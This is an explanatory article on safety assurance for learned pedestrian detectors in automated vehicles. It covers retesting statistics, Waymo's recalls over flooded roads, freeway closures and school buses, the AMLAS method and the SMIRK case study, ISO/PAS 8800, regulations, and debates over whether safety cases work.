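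Fresh data are necessary even when engineers keep the test images out of training, because some of the regions they chose to repair looked bad only by chance. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in each of 720 regions, and engineers test each region with 200 encounters. They should expect an average of two misses per region, but about 37 regions will have five or more. If they apply an update that changes nothing and test those regions on 200 fresh encounters each, the average will fall back to about two misses. To separate this effect from a real improvement, they can run the old version on the same fresh encounters.

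The number of encounters a test needs depends on the required miss rate. For a 1% limit, keeping the chance of a false pass below 5% takes at least 299 encounters without a miss. Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. If a detector's miss rate stays at the limit through three updates, and engineers test each on a fresh sample with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passes is 14%. If they reuse one sample for all three, they will start to choose updates that suit that sample.

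After updating the network, engineers also need to retest the regions that passed before, since the old results describe the old network. They can run every new version on existing recordings, as long as nobody has used those recordings for training. They can then compare the two versions and direct new test drives to the regions where the outputs differ most. They also use the results to revise the safety case.

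### How Waymo restricted driving on flooded roads and freeways

Since 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has restricted operation, made repairs and rechecked performance in several conditions that its vehicles handled poorly, and regulators have published part of the record. Public documents do not show that a learned perception component caused these failures, so the cases are poor evidence about Waymo's detectors. They still help show what an operator does after it finds a weakness.

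Most of the details come from recall reports that Waymo wrote and NHTSA published. In a recall of this kind, Waymo changes the software or permitted operating area of vehicles it owns, without bringing them into a workshop.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The defect was that on faster roads the vehicle might slow but not stop. The detection worked at least in part, but the report does not specify whether the car estimated the depth wrongly or the planning software responded wrongly.

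Waymo restricted operations the same day and decided on a recall four days later. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The excluded region was wider than the weakness because an operator can act on a forecast of heavy rain but can't list in advance which lanes will flood. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing the final remedy. In a statement quoted by Transport Topics, it said it was also working on "additional software safeguards".

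The freeway case took longer and is still unresolved. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

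The report attributes the May events to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a planning error and the second could be a perception error, but the wording does not distinguish between them. Waymo's new software addresses both. According to the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* of 2 July, it recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

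More incidents followed in the autumn. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the enthusiast site AutoSpies' account of the later filings, lists eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo had already narrowed its freeway operations on 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, and it added further limits on 10 and 11 November after the 9 November cases.

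In mid-November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the department acted because three cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame and another had tried to get around a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the US and on 19 November filed a new recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy and said the events had caused no collisions or injuries.

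The public record does not explain why the June repair was insufficient. Engineers may have described the region too narrowly. Tiền Phong reports that patrol cars or work vehicles closed some of the lanes in the autumn cases, and a test set of construction zones with cones would not cover those. But the three cars on 9 November entered a construction area marked with cones, which should have been inside the repaired region.

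The failures may also have been too rare for the retest to find. If a car wrongly enters one closed lane in every 1,000 it approaches, engineers have a 74% chance of seeing no failure in 300 test approaches. They would need about 3,000 approaches without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. Waymo's reports do not give the number of closures in its tests.

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. On 8 May, one of its cars correctly stopped for an officer, but moved off after passing traffic hid the officer, and hit another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong, the software had recognised the signal but did not retain it while the officer was hidden. Better recognition of hand signals in single images would not have fixed this. Waymo had already completed an update for the fault on 6 November.

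### The school-bus regression and the disputed repair

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 began with a software regression. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and afterwards the software sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way.

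The change in prediction was not obviously related to stopping for school buses, so checks should cover more than the behaviour an update is meant to change. The report dates the first known event to 22 September, soon after most of the fleet received the release. In October, engineers examining a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation", but the report does not describe the tests.

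The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). This restriction would have been expensive because it covered a little over eight hours a day. Waymo relied on the update instead, and its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the cars now performed "better than human drivers in this important area".

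Violations continued after the fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the district then recorded its 20th case, and Blad's (2026) *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* reports a total of 23 by late January.

The NTSB, which also investigated the Tempe crash, describes one later case in detail in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, at about 7:55 am, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

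Unlike the failure in the recall report, this one occurred when the car resumed after a person gave it a wrong answer. Retesting the repaired software alone would not have found it. The time restriction Austin had requested would have prevented it regardless of its cause, because the car would not have been on the road at that hour.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy works. NHTSA said it did so because most of the school-bus incidents reported during its investigation had happened after the remedy date of 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

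Both statements can be true because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 25 in the ten school months after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number fell from 10 to 2.5. If the error in the August release had been the only cause, the number should have fallen to about zero, so the later incidents suggest the fix was incomplete or there were other causes.

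Waymo's reply would be stronger if it included a count of encounters. Peña has said that Waymo's cars handle "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000, and schools were open for 20 weeks since March, no violations in 40,000 encounters would put the upper bound on the violation rate at about one in 13,000. This assumes that every violation leads to a citation, which depends on the bus having a camera and the police issuing the citation.

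### Fleet counts and Waymo's safety record

The number of vehicles differs between the documents:

| Document | Vehicles | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation, with the faulty software |
| Flooded-road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generation |
| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, able to drive on freeways without a driver |
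| Two recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation |
| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles under investigation |

Most of the differences come from the growth of the fleet and from which vehicles each recall covers. The query includes 172 fewer vehicles than the 3,067 in the school-bus recall it examines. Waymo may have retired some of them in the meantime, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has explained the gap. The totals count every vehicle that used the software, whether or not it failed. For example, the construction-zone report covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 events.

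Waymo's overall safety record is much better than its recalls alone suggest. The company reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour that led to the school-bus recall.

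A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still fail often around school buses or closed lanes, because those situations make up a small part of 100 million miles. But a single incident isn't necessarily evidence of a defect. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If this account is right, a better detector would hardly have helped, and the remaining question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly there. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools, especially when children arrive and leave.

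## How doubtful regions enter the safety case

The safety case sets out the reasons for deciding whether the vehicle may drive after a restriction or an update. For example, a miss rate of 0.4% in daylight supports a release only if engineers can also show that the limit on the miss rate is strict enough, that the pedestrians in the test resembled those on the route, and that the vehicle stays out of conditions where the detector does worse.

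### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the shuttle does not drive after dark". Evidence is a test result, analysis or record that is relevant to a claim, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proof. Engineers often draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the smaller claims and evidence below it.

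Take the invented detector, which may miss at most 1% of pedestrians, and suppose it runs in a city shuttle that drives at up to 50 km/h. The top claim is that, wherever and whenever the shuttle is allowed to drive, the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians by the time they are 19 m away. The claims below it differ by region:

1. **Daylight.** The detector meets the limit. The evidence is a test with 8 misses in 2,000 encounters, which gives an upper bound of 0.7%.
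2. **Dry nights (known weak).** The shuttle does not operate on dry nights. No detector test can support this claim, so the evidence has to come from tests of the light sensor, the timetable and the software that calls the shuttle back at dusk.
3. **Rainy nights (undecided).** The shuttle does not operate on rainy nights either, but a storm may bring darkness early and catch some shuttles on the road. Engineers use the upper bound of 4.9% here, not the observed rate of zero. If 0.1% of encounters happen this way, the detector misses a pedestrian on a rainy night in at most about 1 in 20,000 encounters.
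4. **Conditions nobody has listed (unexamined).** Engineers have searched for such conditions and will notice new ones in service. The evidence consists of the guide-word analysis, the simulator searches, a random sample of real encounters and a plan for monitoring the fleet.

The same restriction applies to dry and rainy nights, but lifting it requires a better detector for dry nights and perhaps only more tests for rainy ones.

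The argument also assumes that the annotators found nearly every pedestrian in the recordings, that the brakes can slow the vehicle at 8 m/s², and that the daylight tests represent the whole year. If the engineers recorded all 2,000 encounters in summer, the third assumption is doubtful, because a low winter sun may blind the camera. The test result would still be correct, but it would not support the claim.

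### AMLAS stage by stage

Building such an argument from scratch for every project would be slow, so *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, 2021) provides a process and a reusable argument for each stage. The method is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before use and do not change while driving.

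1. **Scoping.** Engineers work out what the vehicle's safety requirements mean for the component. For example, when the car is 50 m from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it. This stage produces the list of requirements allocated to the component.
2. **Requirements.** Engineers turn that list into measurable limits on performance, such as 93% accuracy, and on robustness, such as finding people in any pose. The evidence is a record of how experts or simulations checked that the limits preserve the original intent.
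3. **Data.** Engineers state what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They then collect separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification. The evidence includes a justification of the data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data and the results of checks on them.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate networks and choose one. They keep a log of their decisions and the internal test results.
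5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the network on data the developers have never had, or prove properties of it. They record the results and how they kept the data separate.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the vehicle and test the whole system in realistic scenarios. This stage produces the integration results and a log of erroneous behaviour.

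Doubtful regions come up most directly in the third stage. In one example, a system must recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which gives 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical datasets will have gaps, but they expect developers to identify the missing combinations and explain why the system is still safe without data on them. For a combination nobody has tested, that explanation is often the weakest part of the case, so a reviewer should start there.

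AMLAS covers only the component. Its top-level argument explicitly assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify this. If a carmaker allows a 7% miss rate where 1% is necessary, its engineers can complete all six AMLAS stages and still deliver a dangerous detector.

### SMIRK's requirements and its input monitor

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, and published all 34 documents the method calls for. Their safety case starts from the requirement that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They split this requirement in two for the learned component, which must identify pedestrians when the time to collision falls below 4 seconds and must reject input that does not resemble the training data.

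The input monitor addresses the second requirement. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the part of the image inside the detected box and tries to reconstruct it. If the mean squared error of the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it. An early version that examined the whole image could recognise nightfall or heavy fog but not a traffic cone, because the background masked the difference.

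The table gives the results from the independent test, with and without the monitor.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

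Without the monitor, the detector reports too many false pedestrians, but adding it makes SMIRK miss far more real ones. The last row is a problem for the safety case because the written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-frame runs, while the test report allows 3%. SMIRK with its monitor meets only the looser limit, yet Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all the requirements.

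The extra misses are concentrated in one group. The independent test used three simulated figures: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m:

| Figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

SMIRK missed the boy mostly at distances over 80 m, where the requirements do not apply, but it missed the construction worker mostly at closer range. If each figure appears in about a third of the images within 50 m, SMIRK misses the worker in 8% to 9% of the images that show the worker at that range, which is above the 7% limit. This is probably because the training images contained two men and a woman in office or casual clothes, so the monitor treated the worker as unfamiliar.

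The published results list this group under "males", since the worker is the only adult man in the test. The group is not in the log of known errors, which covers children at long range, pedestrians at the edge of the image and the monitor's poor results at close range. Because of those poor results, the monitor ignores objects less than 10 m away.

Under SMIRK's rules, an object stays rejected once the monitor has rejected it, so one bad frame can prevent braking for the rest of the approach. In the full-system tests, SMIRK braked in all four scenarios with the construction worker and in a slightly varied repeat of each. Even if all eight count as independent tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 31%.

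### Gaps in SMIRK's system tests

For the full-system tests with pedestrians, Borg and colleagues chose 25 scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations and report that these cover every pair of values. They cannot. Six kinds of figure and five walking directions already make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list contains 21. In these scenarios, nobody tested a child or a construction worker walking straight toward the car, so for the complete system this region is unexamined. (The image tests did include it, with a stationary car.)

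The businesswoman, the only figure to approach head-on, started 20 m away and ran toward a car travelling at 58 km/h. The car hit her at almost full speed, but the test counts as passed because the criterion was whether SMIRK started to brake. A safety case for a real vehicle would need a claim about how often and how hard the car may hit someone, or an argument that no car could have avoided this collision.

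Borg and colleagues admit several other limits. Objects appear on the simulated road only when a script places them there, so the detector has had little training in distinguishing pedestrians from other things. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and the pedestrian models include no girls or female road workers. The team also warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The argument for the monitor also depends on the driver. If the monitor rejects a real pedestrian, SMIRK does nothing and leaves the driver in control, which the safety case treats as acceptable. A driverless taxi would need another response, such as slowing down, and engineers would have to rewrite that part of the argument.

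### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a vehicle that use artificial intelligence (AI). It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage data throughout its life cycle, verify and validate the system, analyse its possible errors, and combine the evidence in an assurance argument. It also covers operation, including field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and re-approval after retraining.

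The document sets no universal limit on the miss rate. ISO explains in the introduction that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed product requirements. Developers therefore have to set and defend limits for their own project. They also have to report partial compliance, so a region that falls short, such as dry nights, belongs in the safety argument even when the overall average is good.

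ISO marked the 2024 document for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO first planned to write more publicly available specifications, which it can issue with less formal agreement than a full standard. It dropped one of them, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on 16 March.

On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will contain general requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts may add details for machine learning. Registration is an early step, so carmakers still have only the 2024 document to work with. Work on two supporting reports began in June. One is *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and the other will apply the 2024 document to automotive use cases.

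Two other documents concern the whole automated vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the complete product and an independent assessment of it. It lists topics that the case must address, including machine learning, but lets the developer set the pass criteria. A carmaker could use AMLAS for the detector's argument, ISO/PAS 8800 to check it for gaps, and UL 4600 or ISO/TS 5083 for the argument about the vehicle.

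### What regulators require

None of the main vehicle regulations sets a maximum miss rate for a learned perception component. Regulators judge the vehicle or its driving system, though they may ask for component results as evidence.

**United Nations.** UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, comes closest to a perception requirement because it specifies how far and how wide the sensors must detect other road users. Testers check this on the vehicle, and authorities audit the manufacturer's safety concept. A UN working party has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems that combines a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring in service.

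EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Authorities examine the manufacturer's documents and safety management and test the vehicle. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk for the whole driving system. The EU's AI Act has rules on training data, accuracy and robustness that are more relevant to a detector, but they do not apply directly to vehicles. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

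Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard concerns how the vehicle drives, so the Act does not set a limit for detector results, though a company may need them to show that it complies. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and demand recalls afterwards. Its 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking uses track tests of whole cars, with pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. States decide whether driverless cars may operate. California's 2025 draft rules would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, also for the vehicle as a whole.

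Whole-vehicle evidence is the right basis for a permit, because a good detector is of little use in a car with a bad planner. But a vehicle can pass a few dozen track tests even if its detector fails on construction workers. Regulators will find such a region only if they ask for results by operating condition, or if the manufacturer's safety case includes them.

### Keeping the argument valid after release

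A safety performance indicator, a concept that UL 4600 made prominent, is a measurement attached to a claim, with a threshold that would show the claim to be doubtful or false. A general count of crashes responds slowly and does not show which claim failed. For the shuttle, engineers could use these:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in daylight is below 1% | Late or missed detections in 2,000 randomly chosen encounters | 29 or more |
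| The shuttle does not operate at night | Minutes driven below the permitted light level | Any outside a planned return |
| Engineers have found the common kinds of encounter | New kinds found each month | Number stops falling |

If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, 29 or more misses in 2,000 encounters would occur less than 5% of the time, so a count that high is good evidence that the claim is false. To count the misses, engineers need annotators or a slower, more accurate program to check a random sample of the recordings.

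An update invalidates some of the evidence in the safety case, but not all of it. A new network needs new results for every claim about miss rates, but the brake tests and the labels in the test set remain usable. If the carmaker moves the camera, the recordings may no longer represent what the detector receives. Engineers who have recorded which evidence supports which claim can look up what to repeat, while those without such a record have to repeat everything or guess.

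A field incident may contradict a claim, an assumption or neither. When a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, the failed assumption was about the assistant. If a shuttle fails to detect a person on a skateboard and no claim mentions skateboards, engineers have to add the condition to the safety case and test it.

In 2025, Waymo published its guidelines for approving new software in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They combine criteria such as predicted collision risk, behaviour around vulnerable road users, compliance with traffic rules and experience from the field. Using several criteria is useful because a release can reduce predicted crashes but handle school buses worse. Waymo did not publish the thresholds that a release must meet, so outsiders cannot check how strict the criteria are.

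### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. A strong example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case, completed shortly before, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and they had left many hazards open or unclassified.

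Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, concentrate them on risk, and have people who know the aircraft write them. Other proponents ask authors to record every serious doubt about a claim and how they resolved it, and want independent reviewers to try to refute the argument. These remedies are sensible, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents, because serious accidents are rare and companies that write careful safety cases probably differ from others in many ways.

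SMIRK provides some evidence for both sides. Its developers had no product to sell, kept the final test separate and submitted their work to peer review, but the published conclusion that it met every requirement still relied on the wrong limit. Readers can find this error, and the weakness with construction workers, because the developers published the requirements and the counts for each group. A reviewer given only a summary could not find either problem. Openness therefore seems at least as important as the form of the argument, and commercial safety cases are rarely open.

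### Can anyone calculate confidence in the argument?

Even when each claim in a safety case has good evidence, engineers can rarely combine their confidence in the claims into one number, because they rarely know how the claims depend on each other. Suppose the top claim needs ten claims to hold, and engineers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the combined confidence is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption and otherwise hold, it is 95%. With the worst possible dependence between the claims, it is 50%.

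In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for such calculations. They found that the methods could produce implausible results and that their inventors usually supported them with an illustrative example rather than an experiment or a study of past systems.

This objection still applies to newer proposals. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance designed their parking monitor partly because an earlier safety case for the same system did not include a numerical measure of confidence. Their method also accounts for data quality and test adequacy, but they did not check whether arguments with high scores fail less often.

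Proponents reply that the numbers help engineers find the weakest part of an argument even if the total is wrong. This is reasonable as long as nobody uses the total to approve a release. The objection does not apply to the confidence bounds on miss rates, because these come from counted encounters and a formula whose assumptions engineers can test. Engineers should report those bounds as numbers and explain in words how far they trust the labels, the simulator and the list of conditions.

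### The remainder that nobody has examined

The hardest objection to answer is that engineers can never be sure their list of doubtful conditions is complete, so critics argue that the remaining risk is impossible to measure.

Engineers can estimate part of the risk from kinds of encounter missing from their data. Suppose they choose 10,000 encounters at random and sort them into kinds, such as "adult walking" or "child on a scooter". If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a kind not yet in the sample is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%, by the standard Good-Turing estimate. Even if the detector missed everyone in encounters of these unseen kinds, its overall miss rate would rise by only about 0.12 percentage points.

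This reply works for frequency but not for harm, because the detector may still miss every person of some unlisted kind. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide the kinds, and it goes out of date when a new type of scooter comes into use.

Test driving alone cannot show before release that a system is safe enough. The EU regulation gives the example of fewer than one death per 10 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a company needs about 30 million hours without a death. A thousand vehicles driving 20 hours a day would take about four years to reach that total, and after every major update in that time, the company would have to decide whether the earlier hours still counted.

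Proponents therefore argue for starting with few vehicles at low speeds and expanding as the evidence grows. If one encounter in 100,000 involves an unlisted kind of road user whom the detector always misses, a fleet with 5,000 encounters a day will meet such a person about every 20 days, and a fleet with 500,000 will meet five a day. The small fleet gives engineers time to find the problem before many people are at risk. The first such encounter could still cause harm, so the speed limit matters as much as the size of the fleet.
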